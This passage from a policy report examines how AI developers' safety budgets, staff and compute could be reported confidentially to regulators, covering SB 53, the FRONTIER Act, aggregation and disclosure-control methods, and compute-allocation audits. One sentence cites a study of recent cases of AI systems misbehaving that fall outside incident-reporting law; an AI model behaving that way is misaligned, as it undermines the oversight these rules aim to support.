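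An institute can still get substantial access to models by agreement. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May 2026 that only the UK institute had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview directly. The European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the model and still had no access. This suggests that companies will give access to a body with technical skill and no power to fine them, though it isn't a fair comparison of agreement and law, because the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun.

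California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the original for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state.

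The largest developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. It is due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. In 2025, when the law was still a bill, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described this as sharing internal assessments "under confidentiality". The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

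Resource figures would fit naturally in a quarterly summary of this kind, but the law doesn't require them. California's incident reporting rules also show how much depends on definitions. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Deviant Machines* (2026) examines recent cases of AI systems misbehaving and finds that nearly all of them appear to fall outside the law's definition, though it leaves the full legal analysis to others. If a law on safety resources defined safety as loosely as companies wanted, the state could learn little from the filings even if they all arrived on time.

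### What the bills in Congress would keep secret

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a similar channel to the Commerce Department. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in mid-September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December.

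Like California's law, the proposed FRONTIER Act provides for quarterly summaries of internal risks and limits who can read them. It would go further on redaction by requiring developers to send an Under Secretary of Commerce the full version of any published document they redact. The *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists "risk-prevention mechanisms", along with trade secrets and cybersecurity, among the permitted reasons for redaction. A company might cite risk prevention to withhold a detailed breakdown of its safety staff from the public, but the Under Secretary would still see it.

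The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report on them at least every six months. Companies would publish these reports with redactions. If a federal or participating state official thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per day for each violation.

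The bill would not require figures on safety budgets, staff or compute. It would make developers add up their spending on AI development, because the total determines which duties apply to them. But that total combines training with security and evaluation, so it would not show how much went to each. The Under Secretary could ask for more detail without a new law, since the bill allows regulations that require additional information after each assessment.

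The bill does not fully protect the reports from disclosure. Its FOIA exemption covers only material that the government receives under the section on verification organisations. The quarterly risk summaries come under a different section, so they would depend on the ordinary exemption for confidential business information. The bill also omits the specific reference that Congress has required of secrecy provisions since 2009, and a requester could challenge the exemption in court on that ground. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the quarterly summaries, which might put copies in dozens of offices subject to their own states' public records laws.

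Politico revealed Anthropic's own draft bill on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer periodically. They would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

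Neither summary mentions what the department would have to keep secret. The best clue is Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, on which the company says it based the draft. Anthropic recommends there that developers describe their security programmes to the public at a high level and give an agency the details on request. The same division would suit safety resources, but the framework does not propose it for them.

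In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on thezvi's blog, the policy researcher Charlie Bullock says the draft bill has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information. But he considers it weaker overall, partly because it gives the government much less power to write regulations. That difference matters here because, under the FRONTIER Act, a requirement to report safety resources would most likely come from a regulation.

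Both bills would also override some state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements that developers disclose, to the public or to the state, how they manage catastrophic risks. The ban would probably cover a state law on safety resources. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the part of the company's draft on state law after criticism of the draft, according to a second post by thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

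Congress has other options, including a Senate draft on catastrophic risks by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, mentioned in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A House bill by Nathaniel Moran would have developers report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department could pass the reports to intelligence agencies and the police, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Those agencies would have little use for filings on safety resources, so a law on such filings could reasonably forbid sharing them in this way.

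### Which information should go to whom?

Sixteen companies accepted in principle that governments should receive some information that the public does not when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. As Belfield recounts, they promised to tell the public how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase the danger or where the commercial harm would outweigh the value to society. They would still give the details they withheld to trusted actors, such as their own governments, "as appropriate".

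On a plain reading, a signatory that calls its safety budget too sensitive to publish should share it with its government instead. But each company decides what is appropriate and faces no legal penalty for sharing nothing.

Belfield works out what the clause could mean in the period before a company trains a new model, weighing each item of information's commercial sensitivity against its value to society. One item directly concerns safety resources. Companies would report which internal and external teams will test the model, what resources those teams have, and how many weeks they will get. Others could later compare the plan with what happened. This comparison is more useful than a safety share for checking whether a company rushed its tests, though it would miss most long-term research.

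Belfield expects the burden to be small because companies already have the information. That is probably true of a testing schedule, but companies may not know their total safety compute, since a developer that has never separated safety work from its other research would have to classify every project. He also thinks that filing with a government should raise no concerns under competition law, whereas a private exchange among rivals might.

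*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the subject of the information should determine who receives it. Only governments would receive details of how companies develop models, such as the compute and other resources used in a training run. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and measures to reduce them. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, so they could not use others' findings while withholding their own. Some of the paper's writers worked at Google DeepMind, so the scheme may be a fair guide to what one large developer could accept.

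Safety resources don't fit neatly into either group. A chip count looks like development information, while the number of people who check a model before release indicates something about how well a company reduces risk. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two groups overlap. A sensible compromise would be for companies to report levels only to the government, but shares and methods to independent experts as well. Experts could find weaknesses in a definition without knowing how many chips a company has.

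The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, sorts information by the harm it could do. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Under its tiers, the public would learn the general methods and main findings, and trusted networks, including government agencies, would see detailed methods. Only the developer and the few others who need to know would see a model's specific weaknesses.

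This arrangement gives little support for keeping safety resources secret, because knowing a developer's safety budget would not help anyone build a weapon. But its rule on timing would be useful, since it allows a weakness to be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months. A confidential filing could likewise become public after a year or two, when any training plans it might have revealed would be out of date.

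### Do companies tell a discreet regulator more?

The main argument for secrecy is that a company will be franker with a regulator that does not repeat what it hears. Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, made this argument about banks in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). In his model, a bank knows more about its condition than its supervisor does. If the supervisor passes on what it learns to investors, a weak bank has more to gain from hiding its problems, so the supervisor learns less and has less to pass on.

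Confidentiality could make a developer with a low safety share more likely to report it honestly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company would lose 1 point from awkward questions after an honest confidential filing, and another 6 points in reputation if the figure were published. If it files a false figure, it has a 20% chance of being caught and losing 10 points, for an expected loss of 2 points. The company would therefore report honestly if the filing stayed confidential, losing 1 point instead of 2, but would file a false figure if publication raised the loss from honesty to 7 points.

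The regulator could also make the company honest by checking more often or punishing it more heavily. The company would prefer to publish the truth if the regulator caught more than 70% of false figures at the same penalty, or if the penalty exceeded 35 points at the same rate of detection. Discretion therefore substitutes for good checks and becomes less valuable as they improve.

This makes the argument much stronger for some parts of a filing than for others. A company's computing systems record how many chips each project used, so an inspector could eventually find a false count. But no system records that a safety team thinks its tests are too shallow, or that managers turned down its request for more staff, so the regulator will hear about such problems only if somebody chooses to mention them.

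Banks also have a reason for secrecy that developers lack. Bad news about a bank can lead depositors to withdraw their money within hours and destroy a bank that might have recovered. A developer's customers might leave if it published a low safety share, but they would have no savings to withdraw before other customers did.

The American nuclear industry has used confidential safety assessments for decades. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose safety reports the court protected in *Critical Mass*. INPO's inspectors visit each plant, interview the staff and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

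Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credited this peer pressure with much of the industry's safety improvement. Emergency shutdowns became far less common during the 1980s and 1990s. But the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the confidential ratings.

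The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of confidential warnings. INPO had known about poor management there for years and repeatedly warned the plant's owner, which made no major changes. In March 1987 the government ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives left.

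Nuclear companies also had less to fear from one another than AI developers do. In the 1980s most of them were local monopolies, so a company lost no customers when another learned its rating. They expected a serious accident at any plant to turn the public against all of them. AI developers may share that concern, but they compete for the same customers, staff and chips.

Since 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published safety indicators and most inspection findings for each plant, while ratings by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) have stayed confidential. The industry has kept cooperating with INPO. This suggests that a regulator could publish the countable facts about a developer and keep the frank assessments private.

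There is less evidence from AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each told the European Commission about security incidents before telling the public, according to Financial Express. They did so voluntarily, which supports the idea that companies will talk to a regulator early, but the news was about to come out anyway. The AI Office was also unsatisfied with the documents they volunteered and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

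*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the same trade-off for evaluators who work inside a company. Developers may be more willing to let evaluators in if they publish nothing. But outsiders then cannot judge the quality of the review, and the company faces no public pressure to fix the problems the evaluators find. One option in the paper is to let the company block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review.

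Candid reporting also requires companies to trust the government. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company with that history might give federal officials only what the law required, even if they kept its reports confidential.

### Would the regulator use what it knows?

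Kolt and colleagues say a government body needs four things before it receives confidential information: secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Critics of confidential filing doubt that regulators have all four.

Reading the filings would not take many people. If ten developers filed every quarter and two officials spent two weeks on each filing, the 40 filings a year would take 160 person-weeks, or between three and four full-time posts. Financial Express reports that the EU added 38 people to the AI Office in the summer of 2026, so it could fill that many posts. Finding officials who can tell safety research from capability research would be harder, because developers want to hire the same people and can pay them far more.

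The US government may struggle even to set up the office that would review the reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, identifies this problem, and the bill's text supports it. The bill introduces the Under Secretary in a list of definitions and assigns the position many duties, but it contains no budget for staff. Developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of a registration scheme. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to review every report that a developer submits, which is a useful safeguard if there are staff to do it.

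Closeness to industry is a more serious worry for the safety institutes than for the AI Office. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to complain about a low safety share, because the company could respond by withholding its next model. The AI Office can fine companies, so it doesn't need their goodwill to do its work. But its officials may still hope to work for a developer, and they will hear the developer's explanation of a low figure far more often than anyone else's. Banning officials from joining a supervised company for a year or two after leaving office would help, though it would also make recruitment harder.

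Leaks would hurt developers most if one authority held every company's filings. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings, and traders used the stolen reports to profit from results that companies had not yet announced. Filings on safety resources would attract rival companies and foreign governments more than traders. The authority could reduce the damage by leaving prices and project descriptions out of the filings, deleting old chip counts, and inspecting the most sensitive records on the company's premises. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers require their compliance auditors to review records on site.

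The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders cannot see when a regulator fails to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Because the warnings were confidential, depositors and legislators could not ask why the problems remained unfixed.

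Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced the AI Office's first requests without naming the companies that received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If the office had asked a developer about its safety staff and accepted a poor answer, outsiders would not find out.

A regulator could disclose a good deal about its own work without revealing a company's figures. It could publish how many filings it received, how many led to further questions, how many companies revised their figures, and how long each case took. A legislative committee or an independent inspector could read a sample of the filings in private and report whether officials had followed up on them. Moran's bill provides for similar oversight of the most serious incidents, which the Commerce Department would have to report to congressional leaders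 within 48 hours.

The FRONTIER Act would require an annual report to Congress, but the report would cover only critical safety incidents, not the quarterly risk summaries. If a developer described a growing danger in four successive summaries and the department ignored them, Congress would not learn that from the annual report.

### Enforcing a minimum safety share

Confidential filings would become much more important if a law set a minimum safety share. Suppose developers had to devote at least 5% of their AI research compute to safety each quarter. A company with 30,000 safety chips in a research fleet of 500,000 would comply, at 6%. If it expanded the fleet to 750,000 chips without adding any for safety, its share would fall to 4%. It would then need 37,500 safety chips, so the regulator could order it to add 7,500.

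The regulator could not work out that number from a published percentage. It would also need to see how the company had classified its projects, since a company could reach 5% just by counting mixed work as safety. The public would not need these details to know whether a company had obeyed the law, because the regulator could publish the names of companies that had not.

Such a law would also weaken the argument that secrecy makes companies honest. A developer just below 5% would face a fine if it told the regulator the truth, so it would have a reason to lie even if nobody else saw the filing. The regulator would then have to check the compute figures itself.

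## Can totals be published without revealing each company's figure?

A regulator that holds every developer's confidential filing could publish only the totals. Statistical offices routinely do this with business surveys, collecting each company's turnover or number of employees in confidence and publishing a sum for each industry or region. In Britain, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 makes such surveys compulsory. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* explains that the act also rules out tables that would reveal a business's figures, unless the business agrees in writing.

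Publishing only totals works well for restaurants, because there are thousands of them and none accounts for much of the total. It is much harder to hide individual figures in frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers, one or two of them may account for most of the total, and each knows who the others are.

### What a rival can work out by subtraction

Suppose Developer A uses 60,000 chips for safety, B uses 30,000, C uses 6,000, D uses 3,000 and E uses 1,000. The regulator publishes only the total, 100,000. A member of the public can conclude only that A uses at most 100,000 chips. But B can subtract its own 30,000 and conclude that A uses at most 70,000, which is only about 17% more than the true figure.

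B can estimate A's figure more accurately if it knows something about the smaller developers. Suppose it can estimate their combined 10,000 chips to within 50%, or between 5,000 and 15,000. A must then use between 55,000 and 65,000, and B's estimate is within about 8% of the actual figure.

Statistical offices plan for this kind of rival. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting statistical tables, assumes that the people trying to uncover a company's figure are usually its well-informed competitors. The simplest protection is to require a minimum number of companies in each total, normally three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Five developers would meet the minimum, but meeting it gives little protection if one company dominates. In one of the guide's examples, a region has 51 mining companies and one of them has 99%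 of the turnover, so the region's total reveals that company's figure almost exactly.

Many offices therefore use the p-percent rule, which Cox (2009) calls simple and widely used, and which the US economic census has applied. Under this rule, a total is unsafe to publish if

total − largest figure − second-largest figure < p% of the largest figure.

In the example, 100,000 − 60,000 − 30,000 leaves 10,000 chips. If the regulator sets p at 15, the threshold is 15% of 60,000, or 9,000, so the regulator can publish the total. If it sets p at 20, the threshold is 12,000, so the regulator can't publish it. In effect, the rule requires B's estimate of A to be at least p% too high, and here it is 17% too high. The regulator only has to test B's estimate of A because every other estimate is less accurate. For example, A can subtract its own 60,000 and conclude that B uses at most 40,000, which is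 a third too high.

The regulator also has to keep p secret. Suppose it announced that p was 15 and then published the total. B would know that the total had passed the test, so C, D and E must together use at least 15% as many chips as A. The 70,000 chips that B doesn't use would then be at least 1.15 times A's figure, so A's figure could be at most 70,000 / 1.15, or about 60,870. Announcing p would cut the error in B's estimate of A's figure from 17% to 1.4%.

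If p were 20, the regulator could still publish the total with A's permission. According to sdcTools, when a company accepts the risk, the office protects the largest company that has not accepted it. Here that is B, so the threshold falls to 20% of 30,000, or 6,000, and the remaining 10,000 chips exceed it. A developer with a high safety share might well give permission.

Publishing totals regularly can reveal changes in a company's figure, even if each total passes a test on its own. Suppose the total rises to 130,000 in the next quarter while B still uses 30,000. If the three small developers have hardly changed, B can conclude that A has added about 30,000 chips. B's uncertainty about the small developers made it overestimate A's chip count, but that error largely cancels out when B compares two quarters. Rivals also want to know about changes most, since a sudden change in a developer's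 fleet could reveal its plans.

Detailed breakdowns are harder to publish without revealing a company's figure. Suppose the regulator divides the 100,000 chips into alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, and only A and B have any for interpretability. It would have to withhold the interpretability figure, or A and B could each work out the other's. It would also have to withhold one of the other two figures, or anyone could subtract both from the total to get the one for interpretability. The public would see only the total and one category.

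### What the total hides from the public

Suppose the regulator also collects the size of each developer's research fleet.

| Developer | Safety chips | Research chips | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 600,000 | 10% |
| B | 30,000 | 600,000 | 5% |
| C | 6,000 | 300,000 | 2% |
| D | 3,000 | 300,000 | 1% |
| E | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| All five | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 5% |

The industry's share is 5%, but only B's share is close to that. A reader who saw only the bottom row would not know that A's share is 20 times E's.

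The industry's share can also stay the same while individual companies change a lot. If C, D and E all stopped doing safety research, the share would fall only from 5% to 4.5%. If A also added 10,000 safety chips in the same quarter, the share would not fall at all.

The industry's share can also fall when no company has changed its own. Suppose E expands its research fleet from 200,000 chips to 1.2 million and keeps its safety share at 0.5%. The five developers now use 105,000 of 3 million research chips for safety, so the industry's share drops to 3.5%. The total number of safety chips has risen, so publishing it beside the share would make the fall easier to interpret.

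### Other ways to combine the figures

A regulator could publish something other than an exact total. The table shows what B could learn about A from each option.

| Published figure | Result in the example | What B could work out about A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 100,000 chips | At most 70,000 chips |
| Total in a band | 75,000 to 125,000 chips | At most 95,000 chips |
| Simple average of the five shares | 3.7% | A share of at most 13.5% |
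| Median share | 2% | Very little |
| Anonymous list of shares | 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5% | One of four figures, probably the highest |

Publishing the total as a range protects A well, but it would also hide a 20% rise in the industry's safety chips. If publication is delayed, B can still do the same calculation, but the result will be older. A year's delay would do little harm to readers interested in long-term trends, so it suits totals better than figures meant to influence a company's current plans.

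The simple average counts each developer equally, regardless of size. It passes the p-percent rule more easily than the total does. The five shares add up to 18.5 points, and removing A's and B's leaves 3.5, well above the 2 points that make up 20% of A's 10. The average also falls noticeably, from 3.7% to 3%, if the small developers give up safety research. A regulator that could publish only one number would do better to choose this average than the industry's share, unless it mainly wanted to know how much safety work was being done overall.

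The median is the middle figure, so A could double its share without changing it. But the median of five shares is one company's exact share. The median would also stay at 2% if D and E cut their shares to zero.

The public would learn the most from the anonymous list, because it shows how far apart the companies are, but its figures would also be the easiest to trace to particular companies. If A had already announced its 10%, as Anthropic announced its own share, readers could cross that figure off and would have only four companies to match to the other four figures. Developers with high shares would also have a reason to identify themselves, since readers might otherwise assume they were average. People who want named figures would welcome this, but a developer that agreed to the list because it was anonymous might feel cheated.

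### Adding up figures that nobody has seen

In the examples so far, the regulator has seen every figure. Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method, lets several parties calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a US think tank, gives the example of three people who want to know their average hourly wage. Each splits her wage into several numbers that add up to it and shares only some of them.

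The five developers could do something similar with two computers run by separate organisations. Each developer picks a random number, sends it to the first computer, and sends its true figure minus that number to the second. The result might look like this, in thousands of chips.

| Developer | True figure | Sent to the first computer | Sent to the second computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 217 | −157 |
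| B | 30 | −84 | 114 |
| C | 6 | 45 | −39 |
| D | 3 | 130 | −127 |
| E | 1 | −150 | 151 |
| Sum | 100 | 158 | −58 |

Each computer publishes the sum of the numbers it received, and combining the two sums gives the total, 158 − 58 = 100. In practice the random numbers come from an enormous range, so neither computer's operator can learn anything about A from the number A sent it. But the two operators could recover every figure if they compared their records, so they should be organisations with little reason to cooperate, such as a regulator and an industry body.

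Boston has used this method to study pay. Bestavros, Lapets and Varia's *User-centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-preserving Analytics* recounts how the city and the Boston Women's Workforce Council spent more than a year trying to identify pay gaps by gender and ethnicity, which required payroll data from many employers. Lapets et al. (2018) describe the drawbacks of giving such data to a third party. Everyone has to trust the third party, which is another target for hackers and may want payment for taking on the legal risk.

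Boston University built a system that splits each employer's payroll data into pieces and masks them with random numbers. Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* says the system's server can calculate the difference between men's and women's pay without "ever knowing the pay totals from any individual company". After a pilot in June 2015, 110 employers had joined the council's effort by March 2016. Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code* reports that, across 112,600 employees, women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. The council has since repeated the measurement.

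The method would suit developers that are willing to contribute to a total but don't trust any regulator with their figures. Two authorities that can't legally share their filings might also use it to calculate a joint total. But it hides only the inputs. The published answer is still 100,000, and B can subtract its 30,000. This was less of a problem in Boston because there were so many employers that each one's payroll was a small part of the sum.

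The secrecy also makes errors harder to find. If A entered 60 chips instead of 60,000, the total would be about 40,000, and nobody could look at the individual entries to find the mistake. A deliberate lie would be just as hard to find, so someone would have to check each figure before the company entered it.

### When developers exchange the figures themselves

Developers might prefer to set up a voluntary scheme through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Competition law makes this riskier than filing with a regulator, because rivals who share current figures can use them to avoid competing. If each developer knew how many chips the others would keep for research next quarter, it would also know how much capacity they would have left for customers. Developers could then limit the capacity they sell and charge more for it without discussing prices. They could also use the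 figures to keep safety spending low, since a developer would feel less pressure to spend more if it knew its rivals planned no increase.

For years, US officials had a "safety zone", a set of conditions under which they would normally not challenge an exchange of information. It began in health care, where hospitals took part in surveys of prices and pay, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice later applied it more widely. WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) lists the conditions. A third party had to manage the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than 25% of it on a weighted basis. The results also had to be combined so that nobody could identify a provider's data.

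The total for safety chips would have met the minimum number of developers, with five, but exceeded the limit on each developer's weight, because A accounts for 60% of the chips and B for 30%. Even the total for research chips would have exceeded that limit, because A and B each account for 30% of it. A simple average of the shares might have qualified, since each developer would count for a fifth of it.

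The Department of Justice withdrew the safety zone in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July. A department official, Doha Mekki, had argued that the conditions understated the risks, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges*. She said that using a third party could make an exchange more harmful, and that algorithms had made data older than three months more valuable to competitors. According to JD Supra, she was also concerned that companies could use algorithms to reverse engineer their rivals' data, of which B's subtraction is a very simple example.

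The safety zone was never law, as National Law Review points out, so its withdrawal did not make such surveys illegal. Companies lost a convenient test and now have to judge each exchange under the general antitrust statutes and past cases. A scheme that collected old figures, published the results to everyone and gave members nothing extra would be easier to defend than a private briefing. Developers would be even safer if a law required them to file with a regulator that decided what to publish.

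### Europe's data-centre database

The EU already has such a system for data centres, the buildings that house the chips. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each year to a European database on every centre whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The reports cover energy and water use, among other things. The Commission publishes only totals and averages for each member state and for the EU. For example, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, the Commission reported that renewable sources supplied a weighted average of 87% of the energy used.

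Figures for individual centres are confidential. The regulation classifies them all as information affecting the operators' commercial interests, which is a ground for refusing a request under the EU's access law. The Commission therefore doesn't need an operator to show that releasing a particular number would hurt it.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had proposed identical wording for that clause in early 2024. The Commission added it to the final text almost word for word. An earlier draft had already provided for publishing data in aggregated form, and the Commission told them that confidentiality had always been part of its plan. Ten legal scholars said the clause could breach EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on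 access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, argued that officials should decide case by case which figures deserve protection.

Nobody could use the treaty to obtain a developer's safety share, because that isn't environmental information. But Irion's objection applies equally to AI. If a law made every safety figure confidential in advance, a developer could keep its yearly headcount secret as easily as its chip prices.

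According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each centre. Even with the promise of secrecy, only 36% of eligible centres, about 770, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. The promise may still have helped, since even fewer might have reported without it, but the low response makes the totals hard to use. If more centres report next year, the EU's total energy use will appear to rise even if every centre uses the same amount as before. In the example with five developers, if B didn't report, the total would fall from 100,000 chips to 70,000.

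National figures can also be missing altogether. Only 18 Irish centres reported, and The Journal's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* found no combined Irish figures for 2023 or 2024. It was unclear why.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed to publish more about each centre. Every centre covered by the rules would get a public label grading its energy and water efficiency from A to G, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The energy grade depends on the centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A ratio of 1.15 or less earns an A, and a ratio above 1.9 earns a G. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object. On 9 November, Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) still described the scheme as proposed, with the first labels expected in August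 2027.

The label would not include a centre's total electricity use, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας* (2026), a Greek news report. The Commission would thus publish a ratio for each centre, in bands, and keep the total secret. It wants people to be able to compare similar centres, which national totals would not allow. A regulator could likewise grade each developer's safety share without revealing its number of chips.

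### Which decisions could rest on a total?

A total is most useful for following a trend. If developers' combined safety chips doubled in a year while their research fleets grew by half, safety's share of the industry's research chips would rise by a third, and a legislator could reasonably conclude that the industry was putting more of its effort into safety. The regulator would need to count the same companies each year or publish a separate figure for new ones. A government could also use the total to decide how much safety research to fund itself.

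A total is a poor basis for setting a minimum share. In the example, the industry as a whole devotes 5% of its research chips to safety, but to reach 5% individually, C would need another 9,000 safety chips, D another 12,000 and E another 9,000. A legislature that wanted every developer to meet 5% might see only the total and wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do. The regulator could correct the mistake without naming anyone by announcing that three of the five developers were below 5%.

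Even that announcement would not help a customer or job applicant who wanted to avoid those three companies. They would need a figure, a grade or at least a statement that identified the particular company. E could keep devoting 0.5% of its research chips to safety while benefiting from the industry's average, and A would get no credit for its 10% unless it published the figure itself.

The total's accuracy also depends heavily on the largest return. If A overstated its safety chips by 20%, it would add 12,000 chips to the total, more than C, D and E use combined.

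## How can an outsider check a compute figure?

A company's figure for safety compute comes from an internal record of what its chips were doing. To check the figure, an outsider needs to see that record and know that it is complete. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. It points out that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have much of it.

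The most detailed procedure so far is the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Lifland made the general case for it on 10 November 2026, and Larsen and Dean published the steps a week later. They wrote quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. No developer appears to have tried the whole procedure.

### From a log to a disclosure

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Larsen and Dean sort the jobs into research and development, answering customers' requests, running models for the company's own use, and monitoring. Each entry lists the user, the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours used. A research entry also lists the code and datasets. In one of their made-up entries, a researcher's training job uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

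The log entry for each request a model answers includes the model's name, the number of tokens (the pieces of text it processes) and whether the output will feed into training. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will store no data. An assurer could see how much compute such a customer used, but not what for. AI agents now start many research jobs, so each research entry also lists the agent that started the job and any further jobs it set off.

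The company then converts its chip-hours to those of one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100. The conversion can change the safety share considerably. If a company has 100,000 older chips and 100,000 newer ones, and its safety teams use 10,000 of the older ones, a plain count gives a safety share of 10,000 / 200,000, or 5%. If each newer chip does the work of 2.5 older ones, the fleet is equivalent to 350,000 older chips and the share is 2.9%. If each does the work of 3, the share is 2.5%.

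No single ratio is correct for every job. The United Nations document mentions operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as ways to measure compute, and a new chip may improve much more on one of these than on another. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their ratios so that outsiders can object to flattering ones.

Next, AI systems and people classify each job as capability work or not. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips kept in case others fail, chips that are out of service, and new racks that have not started work. A fleet of 500,000 standard chips has 500,000 × 24 × 14 = 168 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 156 million, the other 12 million, about 7%, were either idle or missing from the log.

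The table gives the full allocation for Larsen and Dean's imaginary company, before and after it moves compute away from capability research. All the figures are invented.

| Use of compute | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
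| Other research, mainly safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean count customer work as capabilities work if it feeds into training, which brings the capabilities total to 66% before the shift and 20% after.

The company would publish an allocation like this, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, the chip ratios, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. It would also publish an analysis of possible mistakes, including an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the third-party auditor, the assurer, could not resolve. The assurer would check the whole disclosure.

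Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a financial report or another document that carries real liability for false statements. They expect this to improve the figures even before an outside audit, because a chief executive and board who might be liable would want their own staff to check the numbers. This seems plausible, since US chief executives have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, which gives them a similar reason to ask questions.

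### Why mixed work counts as capability work

Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering training data, and training more capable models.

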